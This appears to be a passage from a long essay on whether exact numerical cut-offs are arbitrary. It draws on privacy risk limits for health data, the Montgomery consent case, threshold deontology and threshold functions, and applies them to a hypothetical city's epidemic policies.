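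The US standards institute, NIST, published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025, partly because a lack of standards made privacy promises hard to compare. It gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the data. The guidelines arrange a buyer's checks in a pyramid and list common mistakes in turning the mathematics into working software. This helps a buyer find out whether a product delivers the epsilon it claims, but whether that epsilon is low enough for, say, hospital records is a separate judgment.

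### Groups of eleven

Health researchers have an older measure that is easier to explain. After removing names and addresses, they count how many people in the data share the same details that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and region. If k people match, an outsider who guesses which record belongs to one of them has a 1/k chance of being right. Many organisations therefore set a minimum group size, or "cell size". A minimum of 3 limits the risk to 0.33, 5 to 0.2 and 20 to 0.05.

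The European Medicines Agency (2016) publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they want to sell a drug. It advises them to keep every participant's risk of re-identification no higher than 0.09. Applied Clinical Trials' *Sharing Anonymized and Functionally Effective SAFE Data Standard* equates this limit with groups of at least eleven, but 1/11 is 0.0909, so the limit read literally requires twelve. When analysts measure risk simply as 1 divided by the group's size, limits of 0.084 and 0.090 both require groups of at least twelve, so nobody needs to justify choosing one over the other. Raising the limit from 0.090 to 0.091 does need justifying, because it allows groups of eleven.

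The agency justified the value of 0.09 in half a sentence, citing a report from the US Institute of Medicine and "available precedents" for releasing health data to the public. *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (El Emam and Malin, 2015) was the background paper for that report. Companies may use another value if they justify it.

The number then spread much as "one in a million" did. Health Canada adopted it. A drug company applied it to its journal articles as "a conservative figure", according to *Data privacy protection in scientific publications*. *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework* says only, under the heading "Justification for threshold", that the two regulators use it. *Assessing Local Differential Privacy for Compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law* chose 0.09 for data that organisations share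 with each other, although the European agency had recommended it for data released to the public, where nobody can control what readers do.

*De-identifying a public use microdata file from the Canadian national discharge abstract*, which covers about 2.4 million hospital stays, found plenty of precedent for a limit of 0.2, but mostly where a trusted researcher receives the data or signs an agreement. For a public file, the organisation that held the data accepted limits of 0.04 and 0.05. The absence of any agreement is a good reason to go below 0.2, but it doesn't explain why 0.05 is low enough. The only reason given is that the organisation found it acceptable.

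The same project removed every record that indicated HIV or an abortion, because re-identification could harm those patients so greatly that "the only acceptable re-identification probability was zero". Removing the records protects these patients completely, but it also leaves researchers with no data about their care.

Another method is to match a risk that the law already accepts. *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* describes a competition whose organisers wanted to expose people to no more risk than under Safe Harbor, an American rule for removing identifying details from health records. Studies found that data prepared under that rule leave 0.04 percent of people unique. In a file on 100,000 people, anyone who knew the right details could then identify 40 of them. If everyone instead belonged to a group of twelve people with matching details, nobody's risk would exceed 0.09,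 but an attacker who guessed at all 100,000 would correctly identify about 8,300. It isn't obvious which file is safer, because the choice is between protecting the most exposed person and keeping the total risk down, as it was with limits on the risk of death.

*Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) tested the 0.09 limit in practice by having an independent team try to identify 500 American patients from the report of an eye-drop trial. The team found six possible matches, all with low confidence, and each took about 24 hours of work. This is decent evidence that the limit protected those patients. But six suspected matches in 500 is 1.2 percent, far below 9 percent, so a looser limit might have passed the same test. Companies rated the risk in words such as "low" in 61 percent of the dossiers that the European agency had published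 by then, and measured it in only 10 percent.

### An expert panel that would not endorse 0.2

Pilgram and colleagues asked their thirteen experts about a similar cut-off for synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates after learning the patterns in real ones. An attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular person's record was among the real ones. If those records came from a drug trial, the attacker would learn that the person took part.

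Analysts can simulate this attack and give it a score F, which is 1 if the attacker finds every participant and never accuses anyone else. Some attackers would do well just by guessing, so the framework corrects for the score F₀ that a guesser would get:

F_rel = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

The proposed cut-off for F_rel was 0.2, which means the attacker may score at most 0.6 if guessing scores 0.5, and at most 0.28 if guessing scores 0.1. The argument for 0.2 was that several earlier papers had used it.

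The panel agreed with the organisers' other ten statements but reached a stable "consensus on uncertainty" on this one. Some members saw too little evidence for 0.2 in particular. Others objected to any default, because the right value depends on the data and people might adopt the default without thinking about their own case.

The organisers anticipated that objection in their background report, which treats precedent as a starting point. An analyst should make the cut-off stricter if the data are sensitive or a leak could do great harm. The analyst may relax it if people consented or were at least told, or if the release would greatly benefit them or society. A court or regulator can replace it altogether. These are sensible reasons for moving a cut-off, but none determines how far to move it. Two careful analysts could agree that psychiatric records are highly sensitive, and one could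 lower the cut-off to 0.15 and the other to 0.05.

F_rel measures how easily an attacker could learn something, and would be the same for a list of vaccine volunteers as for a list of people with HIV. This keeps judgements about harm out of the measurement, so they all have to be made in the last step, choosing the cut-off. The organisers had picked the panel for technical expertise and included no patients or ethicists, so its reluctance to name a cut-off seems right.

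### What a doctor has to tell a patient

In *Sidaway* (1985), Lord Bridge left the question of which risks a doctor must mention mainly to medical opinion, but thought a judge might insist on a warning where an operation carried "a substantial risk of grave adverse consequences". He gave a 10 percent risk of a stroke as an example. Later British judges concentrated on that phrase instead of on the patient's need to make an informed choice, and for years some even treated the 10 percent as a guide. Members of the privacy panel saw the same danger in naming a default.

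The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) ended the practice. Nadine Montgomery, who was diabetic and just over five feet tall, was expecting a large baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10 percent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't mention it because she thought the danger to the baby was very small, and that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean section, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck during the birth, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

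A percentage rule would not have settled the case, because the answer depends on which risk is counted. The Scottish courts considered the risk of grave injury to the baby. The probability was about 0.2 percent for damage to the nerves of the arm and less than 0.1 percent for cerebral palsy or death, so the courts found no duty to warn. The Supreme Court considered the risk of shoulder dystocia itself, an emergency that can badly injure the mother. Under a 5 percent rule, McLellan would have had to mention the dystocia but not the possible brain damage.

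McLellan's own limit was 4 kilograms. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than that, but she estimated 3.9. That estimate was for 38 weeks. She had arranged the birth for five days later, and she admitted that her estimate for that day would have been over 4. She also ignored the scan's 10 percent margin of error, since otherwise "you would be sectioning virtually all diabetics". The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms at birth.

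The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any material risk of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. Whether a risk is material "cannot be reduced to percentages". The size of the risk matters, but so do the harm's effect on the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and the alternatives.

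Whether a doctor should disclose a small risk can depend on the patient's circumstances as well as the size of the risk. In an Australian case, a surgeon should have warned a woman about a small risk of blindness in her good eye because she was already blind in the other. In an English case, chickenpox in pregnancy carried about a 1 percent risk of serious harm to the baby. The judge observed that a doctor might consider this insubstantial, while the mother might see that it had doubled the risk she already faced.

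No single percentage suits every patient, because the level of risk that should change a decision depends on how the patient weighs the outcomes. Suppose a woman considers a complication 20 times as bad as having a caesarean. Other things being equal, she should prefer the caesarean once the risk of the complication exceeds 1 in 20, or 5 percent. If she minds the operation less and considers the complication 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A doctor can estimate the risk of the complication but has to learn the ratio from the patient.

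The court's other main reason was that patients should decide for themselves how much risk to take. Doctors learn from their training how likely a complication is, but not how much risk someone else should accept. If the profession's customs determined what doctors had to disclose, how much patients were told would depend on how much their doctors respected them.

### What is lost without a number

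If doctors had to disclose every risk of 1 percent or more, a hospital could print a list of risks for each operation, a doctor would know when the duty was met, and a patient could check. The UK Supreme Court's test has no such figure. The court accepted that this would make the outcome of lawsuits less predictable, but thought it tolerable in order to protect patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. It also kept an exception that lets doctors withhold information that would seriously damage a patient's health. The exception has no figure either, and the court had to warn doctors not to abuse it.

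Some of this loss seems avoidable. *A reasonable patient*, guidance from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors, describes the judgment as a move away from "non-disclosure of a risk based on percentages". The court's reasons are strong against a percentage below which doctors may stay silent, but much weaker against one that only requires them to disclose the risks above it. A hospital could tell its doctors to mention every serious risk above 1 percent, and any smaller one that might matter to the particular patient. In its guidance, the General Medical Council already takes a similar approach without numbers, telling doctors to mention serious outcomes even when they are very unlikely, and minor ones if they are frequent. A 1 percent threshold would still be somewhat arbitrary, but if it were set a little too high, the general test would still protect the patient.

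### Exact meaning and agreed meaning

Everyone who follows the mathematics will agree on what ε = 5 allows, but they may disagree completely about whether a city may use it. Courts in Britain, Canada and Australia agree on why a risk has to matter to the patient, but none of them can express this test of materiality as a percentage. The limit of 0.09 has a fairly exact meaning and is widely used, largely because its users copied it from others.

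The city could try to derive epsilon from a moral judgment. Suppose residents agree that the published figures should never raise anyone's suspicion that a neighbour is infected from 1 percent to more than 10 percent. The odds may then rise from 1 in 99 to 1 in 9, a factor of 11, so epsilon can be at most ln 11, or about 2.4. But under the same epsilon, an employer's suspicion that starts at 10 percent could rise to 55 percent. To hold the employer to 20 percent, the city would need an epsilon of about 0.8, which with the usual method means about three times as much noise in every count. The city would have to decide on grounds other than mathematics whether to set epsilon for people who start with a 1 percent suspicion or for the employer.

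## Is any exact cut-off arbitrary?

A cut-off is arbitrary when no reason favours it over nearby values. Regulators, courts and statisticians can usually explain why they need a limit on harm, and often why it should be roughly where it is, but rarely why it should be 0.09 instead of 0.08, or 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 9,000. Moral philosophers have studied a starker version of this problem by asking how many lives must be at stake before it is right to kill an innocent person.

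### Threshold deontology

Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would do more good than harm. The strictest deontologists allow no exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Many deontologists find this strict view too hard to believe and accept threshold deontology, also called moderate deontology. It holds that killing or torturing an innocent person is wrong unless enough is at stake.

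The American legal philosopher Michael Moore declared himself a threshold deontologist in a 1989 article on torture. According to *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) by Larry Alexander, a critic of the view, Moore holds that nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that torture becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, if enough people are in danger. On a simple version of the view, the threshold is the same for every kind of wrong. On a sliding-scale version, it rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a baby needs a stronger justification than stepping on a snail.

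The number of lives at which the ban on torture stops applying is an override level, whereas the city's 0.40 for harm to information is a ceiling. In both cases, the verdict reverses at one point on a scale of many small steps, so most arguments about one apply to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the location of the threshold as the first difficulty for the view that the ban stops applying when enough lives are at stake. If the threshold is a thousand lives, it is hard to explain why it isn't nine hundred or two thousand.

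### Four claims that cannot all be true

Anthony Ellis gives the problem its sharpest form in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992). Terrorists threaten to kill a hostage unless a bystander murders somebody else. Call this murder, which would save one person, Act 1. Act 2 is murdering one person to save two, and so on up to Act 400, which would save everyone on a hijacked plane. A threshold deontologist thinks Act 1 is wrong and, let us suppose, that Act 400 is right. Such a person seems committed to four claims:

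1. There is some number at which the wrong act becomes right.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way to specify that number.
3. That number divides right from wrong.
4. The division between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

If a numerical limit marks the division between right and wrong, and nobody can specify the number except arbitrarily, then the division is arbitrary too. It is therefore inconsistent to call only the number arbitrary.

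The simplest defence of an exact threshold is to give a reason for the number, but Ellis thinks no one can explain why a particular amount of harm makes murder right. Someone might defend a threshold of 10 by pointing out that ten deaths are far worse than two. Ellis calls this silly, because it would be just as true if the threshold were 30. Deontologists believe that murder is wrong in itself, whatever its consequences, but the only reason for committing it here is its consequences, and there seems to be no common measure for weighing one against the other.

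That last step is the easiest to doubt. People often compare things that have no common unit. Almost anyone would break a promise to meet a friend for lunch to save a drowning stranger, and almost nobody would break it to spare the stranger a short walk. But we can be confident in such comparisons only at the extremes, so they can support the claim that the threshold lies somewhere between Act 1 and Act 400, but not the claim that it lies at Act 57.

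Other philosophers say that a wise person finds the threshold by judgment, without a formula. Ellis accepts that the wise person need not be able to explain how, but argues that some considerations must bear on the answer, and that appealing to judgment without them offers "a label for a problem as its solution". A defender could reply that skilled people often respond to things they can't list, as when an experienced nurse sees that a patient is getting worse before any reading changes. But colleagues can check the nurse's judgment against what happens to the patient, whereas nothing that happens after Act 30 would show that 30 was the right number. The nearest substitute for such a check is agreement among people with good judgment, but even judges in the same courthouse disagreed when they put a number on "reasonable doubt".

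An exact cut-off might exist without anyone knowing it. Ellis compares this idea with the belief that a foetus becomes a person at some precise but unknown moment. He thinks that belief is false but sensible, because there may be facts about persons that we don't understand. In the murder cases he can't see what is left to learn, since we already know how many people will die, and the twenty-seventh has no hidden feature that could make the difference. An opponent could reply that a boundary might exist even if no discovery would reveal it, as some philosophers believe about ordinary words such as "bald". But the council still has to set a number, and it has no better reason to choose 0.40 if the true ceiling is unknowable than if it doesn't exist.

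### Vague boundaries

Ellis says the most popular reply is that the boundary is vague. A bald man who gains hairs one at a time eventually stops being bald, although no single hair makes the difference. In the same way, the murders might gradually become less wrong until some are clearly right.

Ellis accepts that wrongness may come in degrees and that the series may be continuous, since saving 56 people and the manuscript of a good novel falls between saving 56 people and saving 57. But he objects that a vague boundary needs a reason for its position just as a sharp one does. One person may say that murder becomes right roughly between Acts 50 and 60, and another may say roughly between 7 and 20. The way people use colour words settles roughly where red turns into orange. Ellis thinks agreement can't settle a moral boundary in the same way, because a person must be able to judge that the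 whole group is mistaken.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025), a paper on what a being needs in order to matter morally, distinguishes vagueness from arbitrariness. A threshold is vague if there is no fact about which side some cases fall on. It is arbitrary if its level lacks sufficient justification. A vague threshold can also be arbitrary, because the zone of doubtful cases has edges too, and a being just inside the zone is almost identical to one just outside it. Even if those edges are themselves vague, a legislator who writes a special rule for doubtful cases still has to say which cases those are.

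The remaining way to avoid the contradiction is to accept that the division between right and wrong may be arbitrary. Ellis says a threshold deontologist can't accept this, because the view is that murder becomes right when the alternative is *bad enough*, which would be false if anyone could simply pick the number. He also rejects accepting all four claims and living with the contradiction, because cases like these do occur and a contradictory theory can't guide anybody through them.

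Ellis's argument is strong against exact numbers but weaker against ranges. He regards even the range from Act 1 to Act 400 as arbitrary and grants it only for the sake of argument. But somebody who is sure that murdering one person is wrong if it saves one other, and right if it saves a million, already has a range. That person is probably surer of both verdicts than of any theory about which considerations can be compared. A similar claim about the city's policies would be that asking infected people whom they met is acceptable, but publishing everybody's medical records and movements is not.

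### The charge that thresholds are ad hoc

Alexander mainly objects that deontologists add thresholds only to escape embarrassing examples, and that nothing else in their view requires them. A central deontological idea is that people are not resources for others to use, yet Alexander says threshold deontologists would have us switch "to being resources for others" when the numbers get high enough (quoted in Cook 2017, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*).

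Cook also retells two of Alexander's cases, in which the police may torture an innocent person only if at least 100 lives are at stake. In one, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs, and the police torture his innocent mother to make him talk. Once he reveals the location of one hostage, only 99 are in danger, so the police must stop and let them die. In the other, there are 99 hostages from the start. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which brings the total to 100, so they are now allowed to use torture.

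The police could avoid the absurd stop by judging the operation once, as a whole, and counting the hostage they have already saved. But then they would be torturing someone to save 99 people, which the rule forbids anyone to start doing. The wheelchair trick, which resembles padding a min-max scale with an extreme option, is easier to block by not counting people whom the police themselves have put in danger. Someone has a motive to manipulate a count whenever a small change in it would reverse the verdict.

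*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in Heidi Hurd's volume of essays on Alexander's work, answers the charge that the threshold is ad hoc. It argues that the more stringent obligation wins in every case. In everyday cases that is the obligation not to kill, and in a catastrophe it is the obligation to prevent the catastrophe. The same morality applies throughout, so the threshold is not an afterthought. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't locate the threshold. Doing so would require measuring how stringent each obligation is without first looking at which one wins. The chapter acknowledges that "stringency" needs a definition that doesn't beg the question.

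Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, argues that deontology itself gives a reason for thresholds, because respecting people means giving weight to everyone a decision affects as well as leaving them alone. Suppose a bomb will kill 10,001 people unless Janik kills a bystander who has the detonator inside him. Johnson thinks there is something insincere in an absolutist's claim to take the 10,001 into account when no number of people could change the verdict. So there must be some number that would change it. The bystander still has a claim, which shows in the special remorse a decent person would feel after killing him, even if killing him was right. Since most deontologists think doing harm is worse than allowing it, Johnson concludes that the threshold must be far above the point at which killing saves slightly more lives than it takes, which still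 leaves a very wide range of possible thresholds.

### Letting common intuitions decide

Cook agrees with Ellis that the wrongness of murder and the badness of its alternatives have no common measure. For Cook, the purpose of moderate deontology is to organise common-sense morality, so a group's considered judgments determine its thresholds, which can be located by finding out what people think. The result is a range that starts where people, on average, become unsure and ends where they become sure again. For example, murder might be wrong before Act 50, permissible but not obligatory from Act 50 to Act 100, and obligatory after that. The range may differ between cultures.

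This gives a reason to prefer one number to its neighbours, which is that it is the group's number, but that may not be a moral reason. Ellis had already imagined that everyone agreed on 50 and nobody could say why, which he called "an utterly bizarre mystery". Alexander later said that even near-universal agreement on 56 would need some deeper explanation. Cook replies that moderate deontologists take common intuitions for granted and don't have to explain them. He adds that people can revise their judgments as they reflect and argue.

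But someone who thinks the group's threshold is too low can then only hope that the group changes its mind. That is a serious defect in a constraint meant to protect people from the majority.

Averaging also brings back the problem of arbitrariness, because the result depends on which average is used. If five people put the lower edge at 5, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 lives, the mean is 235 and the median is 50. Cook would leave out people who would never allow the murder and people who would allow it whenever it saves more lives than it takes, because both reject common sense. That may be reasonable, but it requires deciding which answers are acceptable before counting them. Officials can still learn what people value from public deliberation, but deliberation doesn't make a number correct.

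### When a rule and its exceptions serve the same aim

Ellis thinks speed limits are easier to defend than the limit on murder. Getting someone with a heart attack to hospital is a good excuse for speeding on an empty road, but being late for dinner isn't. Nobody can say exactly how serious the emergency must be, but people know how to argue about it, because speed limits exist to reduce danger to life and limb, which is also what the excuse is about. If speeding adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone and raises the patient's chance of survival by 1 in 20, the exception is easy to defend. If it raises that chance by only 1 in 9,000, the case is close, and better estimates could decide it.

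Whether a ceiling on harm to life meets this condition depends on why the city has the ceiling. If the aim is to keep total deaths low, a policy that kills 200 residents and saves 2,000 serves that aim, and the only dispute is about the estimates. But then the ceiling is no longer a side constraint of Nozick's kind. If the aim is to stop the city from killing some residents for the benefit of others, saving 2,000 lives does not serve it, even though an analyst can count deaths on both sides. Britain's rule on safety precautions has no common unit until someone decides what preventing a death is worth in pounds.

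A ceiling on harm to liberty meets the condition when the reason for exceeding it is also to protect liberty. Suppose a strict lockdown of three weeks would spare the same residents a milder one of three months. Both options restrict their liberty, so the council can argue about which loss is greater. If the lockdown's benefit is lives saved, the council can't make the same kind of comparison. Surveys that ask people whether they would rather spend a month in jail or suffer an assault are meant to provide a common measure by treating both as harms to a person. That works for people who think detention is wrong because of the harm it does, but not for those who treat the ban on preventive detention as a side constraint.

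The condition is met least often for information. Phone tracing would meet it if the realistic alternative were worse for privacy, for example if health officials would otherwise demand everyone's bank records to work out who had been where. In the epidemic as described, phone tracing is better than manual tracing because of its benefit to health, which the information ceiling isn't meant to protect. The census officials also weighed privacy against a different aim, accurate electoral districts. British doctors may withhold a warning that would seriously damage the patient's health. The aims differ here too, because the rule protects the patient's choice and the exception protects their health. But both interests belong to the same person, so comparing them is less hopeless than comparing the interests of strangers.

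### Three complaints

Someone who calls a cut-off arbitrary may mean that there is no reason to draw a line at all, that there is no reason to prefer this value to its neighbours, or that the line treats people very differently although their cases are nearly equal. The second complaint is arbitrariness in the strict sense. Defenders of thresholds often answer only one of these complaints but write as if they had answered all three.

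The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, objects to "the very idea of this sort of sharp cutoff point", wherever anyone puts it. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, answers this kind of objection on behalf of theories on which everybody should have enough of certain goods. Drawing a threshold is the same thing as dividing a scale into ranges, so a good reason to treat the ranges differently is a good reason for a threshold, even if its exact level is in dispute. For example, after the tsunami of 26 December 2004, nobody needed a precise poverty line to see that many people lacked food and shelter.

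The reply works only if there really are different ranges. Someone who thinks that helping people matters more the worse off they are would also have sent aid after the tsunami, without using any threshold. A defender of a threshold has to identify something besides the amount that changes along the scale.

Sometimes that change also determines the exact value. In Timmer's example, once Kris has enough food to be well nourished, more food does nothing further for that aim, so the threshold belongs at that point. Similarly, water freezes at a particular temperature because of its chemistry. Limits on harm to rights seldom have such a point. For example, each further step of surveillance takes away a little more privacy, and the loss doesn't start or stop at 0.40.

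*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) distinguishes natural thresholds, which researchers can discover, from political ones, which people adopt because they can't otherwise say what they owe each other. The exact level of a political threshold may be arbitrary without being objectionable, provided that a fair democratic procedure selected it and people can challenge it. For unclear cases, Timmer suggests a default, such as treating a person as not having enough until someone shows otherwise. The equivalent for a ceiling would be to treat a doubtful score as a breach.

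A fair procedure gives residents a reason to comply with 0.40, but no reason to think it better than 0.41. A council that had voted for 0.41 could defend its choice in the same way. Limits on probability face the same objection. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney considers a rule that permits an act if the chance that it violates a constraint is below some threshold, and notes that this threshold also seems arbitrary and unmotivated.

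The complaint about nearly equal cases needs a different answer, which *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* provides. Suppose beings have a higher moral status if they have some mental capacity to at least degree 5. On the usual view, a being with degree 6 might have a status of 10, and one with degree 4 a status of only 4. The paper accepts that the threshold is arbitrary and concludes that less should depend on it. Status should rise only moderately at the threshold, and any large difference in status between two beings should come from a large difference in their capacity. Similarly, telling children that they may play outside until it gets dark is harmless because little depends on the exact minute.

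This answer is demanding because, if a three-year-old child is just above the line and a dolphin is just below it, the child's interests can't count for much more than the dolphin's. The paper accepts that consequence and adds that anyone who also believes all people are equal must give up the idea that people are far superior to every other animal.

### Phone tracing and the missing 0.05

All three complaints apply to the city's rejection of policy C, compulsory phone tracing, for exceeding the information ceiling by 0.05.

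The city could justify a ceiling on information only by naming something that changes as the score rises. For example, lower-scoring policies might collect records that help to trace an infection, while higher-scoring ones collect records from which officials could reconstruct anyone's social life. If the policies between 0.25 and 0.45 only collect more of the same data, without such a change, the complaint succeeds, and a weight would suit the city's reasons better than a ceiling.

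The complaint about neighbouring values is less troubling here than it looks, because phone tracing fails under a ceiling of 0.39, 0.40 or 0.41. The city can reject it without defending one of these ceilings against the others, but it must defend setting the ceiling below 0.45. The anchors can help with that. Suppose 0.40 stands for a record that stays on a resident's phone until the resident chooses to release it, while policy C sends every record straight to a city server. Then the 0.05 gap reflects a difference that residents can understand and argue about. If nobody can describe such a difference, the city is rejecting a valuable policy because of a gap that its own scale can't measure.

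The charge of unequal treatment fits this ceiling less well, because the ceiling applies to policies, which have no claim to be treated equally. A milder form of phone tracing that scored 0.40 would pass, but C is not wronged by failing. The charge is more natural when a cut-off applies to people, who do have such a claim, as when a risk score of 6 puts one defendant in jail while another with a score of 5 goes home. In the city, the people with a complaint are the residents who would have escaped infection under phone tracing. They can ask why 0.05 on a scale mattered more than their health.

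The city could follow the moral status paper and make less depend on the line, perhaps by subtracting points for each 0.01 by which a policy exceeds a ceiling. At 2 points, phone tracing would finish with 60 and beat manual tracing, which has 55. At 3 points the two would tie, and at 4 manual tracing would win. Exceeding the ceiling by 0.01 would no longer rule a policy out, but the council would have to choose between 2 points and 4, which is no easier than choosing between 0.40 and 0.45. The ceiling would also stop being a constraint, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any breach. A better compromise might be to send policies just over the ceiling to a public vote, with an expiry date if they pass. The line would then determine who has to approve a policy and for how long, and a small error in placing it would matter less.

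### The case for a public line

A city can defend a ceiling of exactly 0.40 without believing that 0.40 is better than 0.41. According to Ellis, a law's purpose gives lawmakers a range that isn't arbitrary, and they choose an arbitrary point within it. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* uses the voting age as an example. Almost everybody agrees that 3 is too low and 30 too high, and argument may narrow the choice to somewhere between 16 and 21. After that a country has to pick an age, and 18 is an acceptable choice.

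A published number helps people plan and spot favouritism much better than an instruction to avoid "excessive" intrusion would. Engineers designing a tracing system can find out what they may build before they build it, and a resident who objects can check the system's score against the limit. Favouritism is easier to spot because the mayor's preferred policy has to meet the same figure as every other policy.

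A fixed ceiling is also harder to raise little by little. An official who wants phone tracing will correctly point out that 0.05 is a small amount. If the council therefore raises the ceiling from 0.40 to 0.45, the next official can use the same argument for 0.50, and ten such steps lead to 0.90. No single step is much worse than the one before, so without an agreed limit there is no obvious point at which to refuse. This protection depends on the council fixing the ceiling before it sees the scores. Otherwise the official can press for a ceiling that suits the policy instead of having to ask for an exception later.

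But a ceiling of 0.90 would have all these advantages. The city could publish it, apply it to everyone and refuse to move it, while permitting intrusions far worse than phone tracing. The argument from convention justifies having a line somewhere within a defensible range, but it doesn't justify the range itself. Ellis takes the range from the purpose of the law, which works for speed limits because most people agree on their purpose. Residents may disagree about the range for a ceiling if they disagree about whether it exists to keep total harm low or to stop the city from using some people for the sake of others. Custom can't settle the range either. The moral status paper warns that if social conventions decided who matters morally, they could entrench prejudice, for instance against disabled people. A convention about privacy could likewise reflect the indifference of people who have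 nothing to hide.

Whether the exact cut-off matters for phone tracing depends on the upper end of the range of ceilings the city can defend. If the city can show that any acceptable ceiling on information lies between 0.30 and 0.44, phone tracing exceeds all of them, and the choice of 0.40 is a harmless convention. If the defensible range is 0.35 to 0.50, the council may still choose 0.40, but it could have chosen 0.45 with equal justification and adopted phone tracing. If it does choose 0.40, the city forgoes the extra 15 points of benefit because of a convention, and the council should tell residents so instead of telling them that phone tracing violates their rights.

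## How large a benefit may override a limit, and what a stricter limit costs

The city's information ceiling of 0.40 rules out compulsory phone tracing, which would bring 15 extra points of benefit. If phone tracing offered 500 extra points, many people would want the city to allow it despite the ceiling. The override level is the extra benefit required for such an exception, set either as a single number or as a formula that depends on the size of the breach. Keeping the ceiling means losing those 15 points, and some economists would use losses of this kind to decide where the ceiling should be.

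### Threshold functions

The legal scholars Zamir and Medina (2010), in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose combining moderate deontology, which they think lacks precision, with cost-benefit analysis, which they think lacks moral constraints. They do this with formulas they call threshold functions, which determine whether an act that infringes a constraint does enough good to be permissible. To build one, an analyst has to decide which benefits and harms count, what shape the function has and how high the threshold is. These choices can vary with the subject. In their chapter on free speech, for example, they consider how to treat harms that are small, unlikely or far in the future, and whether different categories of speech need different thresholds.

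The simplest functions are additive or multiplicative. Suppose an act kills H people and saves B others. An additive function permits it if B − H > K, where K is a fixed number of lives. A multiplicative function permits it if B > m × H, where m is a fixed multiple. An analyst can also require the act to pass both tests. The table sets K at 50 and m at 10.

| Act | Net gain | Ratio | Additive test | Multiplicative test | Both |
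| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kill 1 to save 20 | 19 | 20 | fails | passes | fails |
| Kill 1 to save 70 | 69 | 70 | passes | passes | passes |
| Kill 100 to save 200 | 100 | 2 | passes | fails | fails |
| Kill 100 to save 2,000 | 1,900 | 20 | passes | passes | passes |

The additive test becomes more lenient as the numbers grow. If an act saves two people for each one it kills, the net gain equals the number killed, so the act passes any additive test once it kills enough people. The multiplicative test with m = 10 never allows an act with that ratio, but it allows killing one person to save 11.

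The two forms can also lead the city to opposite decisions. Manual tracing is the best admissible policy. Phone tracing adds 15 points of benefit over it and exceeds one ceiling by 0.05, while the lockdown adds 25 points and exceeds two ceilings by a total of 0.17. If the council overrides a ceiling for any gain of more than 20 points, it can adopt the lockdown but not phone tracing. If it instead requires a gain of 200 points per unit of excess, it can adopt phone tracing, which needs 10 points, but not the lockdown, which needs 34. The second rule also adds a breach of the ceiling on life to a breach of the ceiling on liberty, so the council would have to decide how the two scales compare, which the ceilings alone do not require.

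### Very large numbers

The American legal scholar Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, doubts that any such formula fits people's moral judgments. We might think it right to kill ten innocent people only if that saves 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But if an atomic bomb would kill 10 million innocent people and save the entire human race of 7 billion, the ratio would be only 700 to 1. A fixed multiple of 1,000 would therefore forbid using the bomb, which Wonnell thinks might seem quite inappropriate.

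An additive function permits the bomb but is too lenient when the number killed is large. If saving 10,000 people is just enough to justify killing ten, then K, the required surplus of lives saved over lives lost, is about 9,990. The same K would permit killing 10 million people to save 10,010,000.

A curve can avoid both results. Suppose that each time the number killed rises tenfold, the number of lives an act must save rises eightfold instead of tenfold. Killing ten people would still require saving 10,000, but killing 10 million would require saving about 2.6 billion, so the bomb would be permissible. Zamir and Medina treat the function's shape as a choice, so they could adopt such a curve.

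However, an official could get around the curve by combining operations. Suppose ten operations would each kill ten people and save 9,000. Each fails, because killing ten people requires saving 10,000. If the official presents them as one operation that kills 100 and saves 90,000, it passes, because killing 100 people requires saving only 80,000. An additive function has the same weakness. Under a fixed ratio, combining identical operations does not change whether they pass, although an official could still hide a bad operation by merging it with a very good one.

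Wonnell suspects that the small case and the atomic bomb are separate moral issues that no single line can connect. Some deontologists similarly think that ordinary ideas of right and wrong don't apply to catastrophes. If they are right, we can't use a formula that fits everyday cases to judge catastrophes, or use a judgment about the end of humanity as evidence of how a city should treat its residents' contacts.

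### Who chooses the parameters

Wonnell's other main objection is political. A government that uses threshold functions has many choices to make, and can make them to suit a policy it already favours. Before it picks K or m, it has to decide which act the constraint forbids. When speech damages a person's reputation, the constraint might apply to the speaker for harming that person, or to the government for silencing the speaker. In the city, a councillor who favours phone tracing could say that the real breach is exposing residents to an infection that the city could have traced. Anyone who opposed tracing would then bear the burden of proof.

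Suspending constraints whenever everyone would have agreed to it in advance carries a related danger. Before an epidemic, every resident might expect phone tracing to help their health more than it harms their privacy. Wonnell would still "worry greatly" about officials who could override a right because people would supposedly have waived it, and suggests that the idea of inalienable rights partly reflects this fear.

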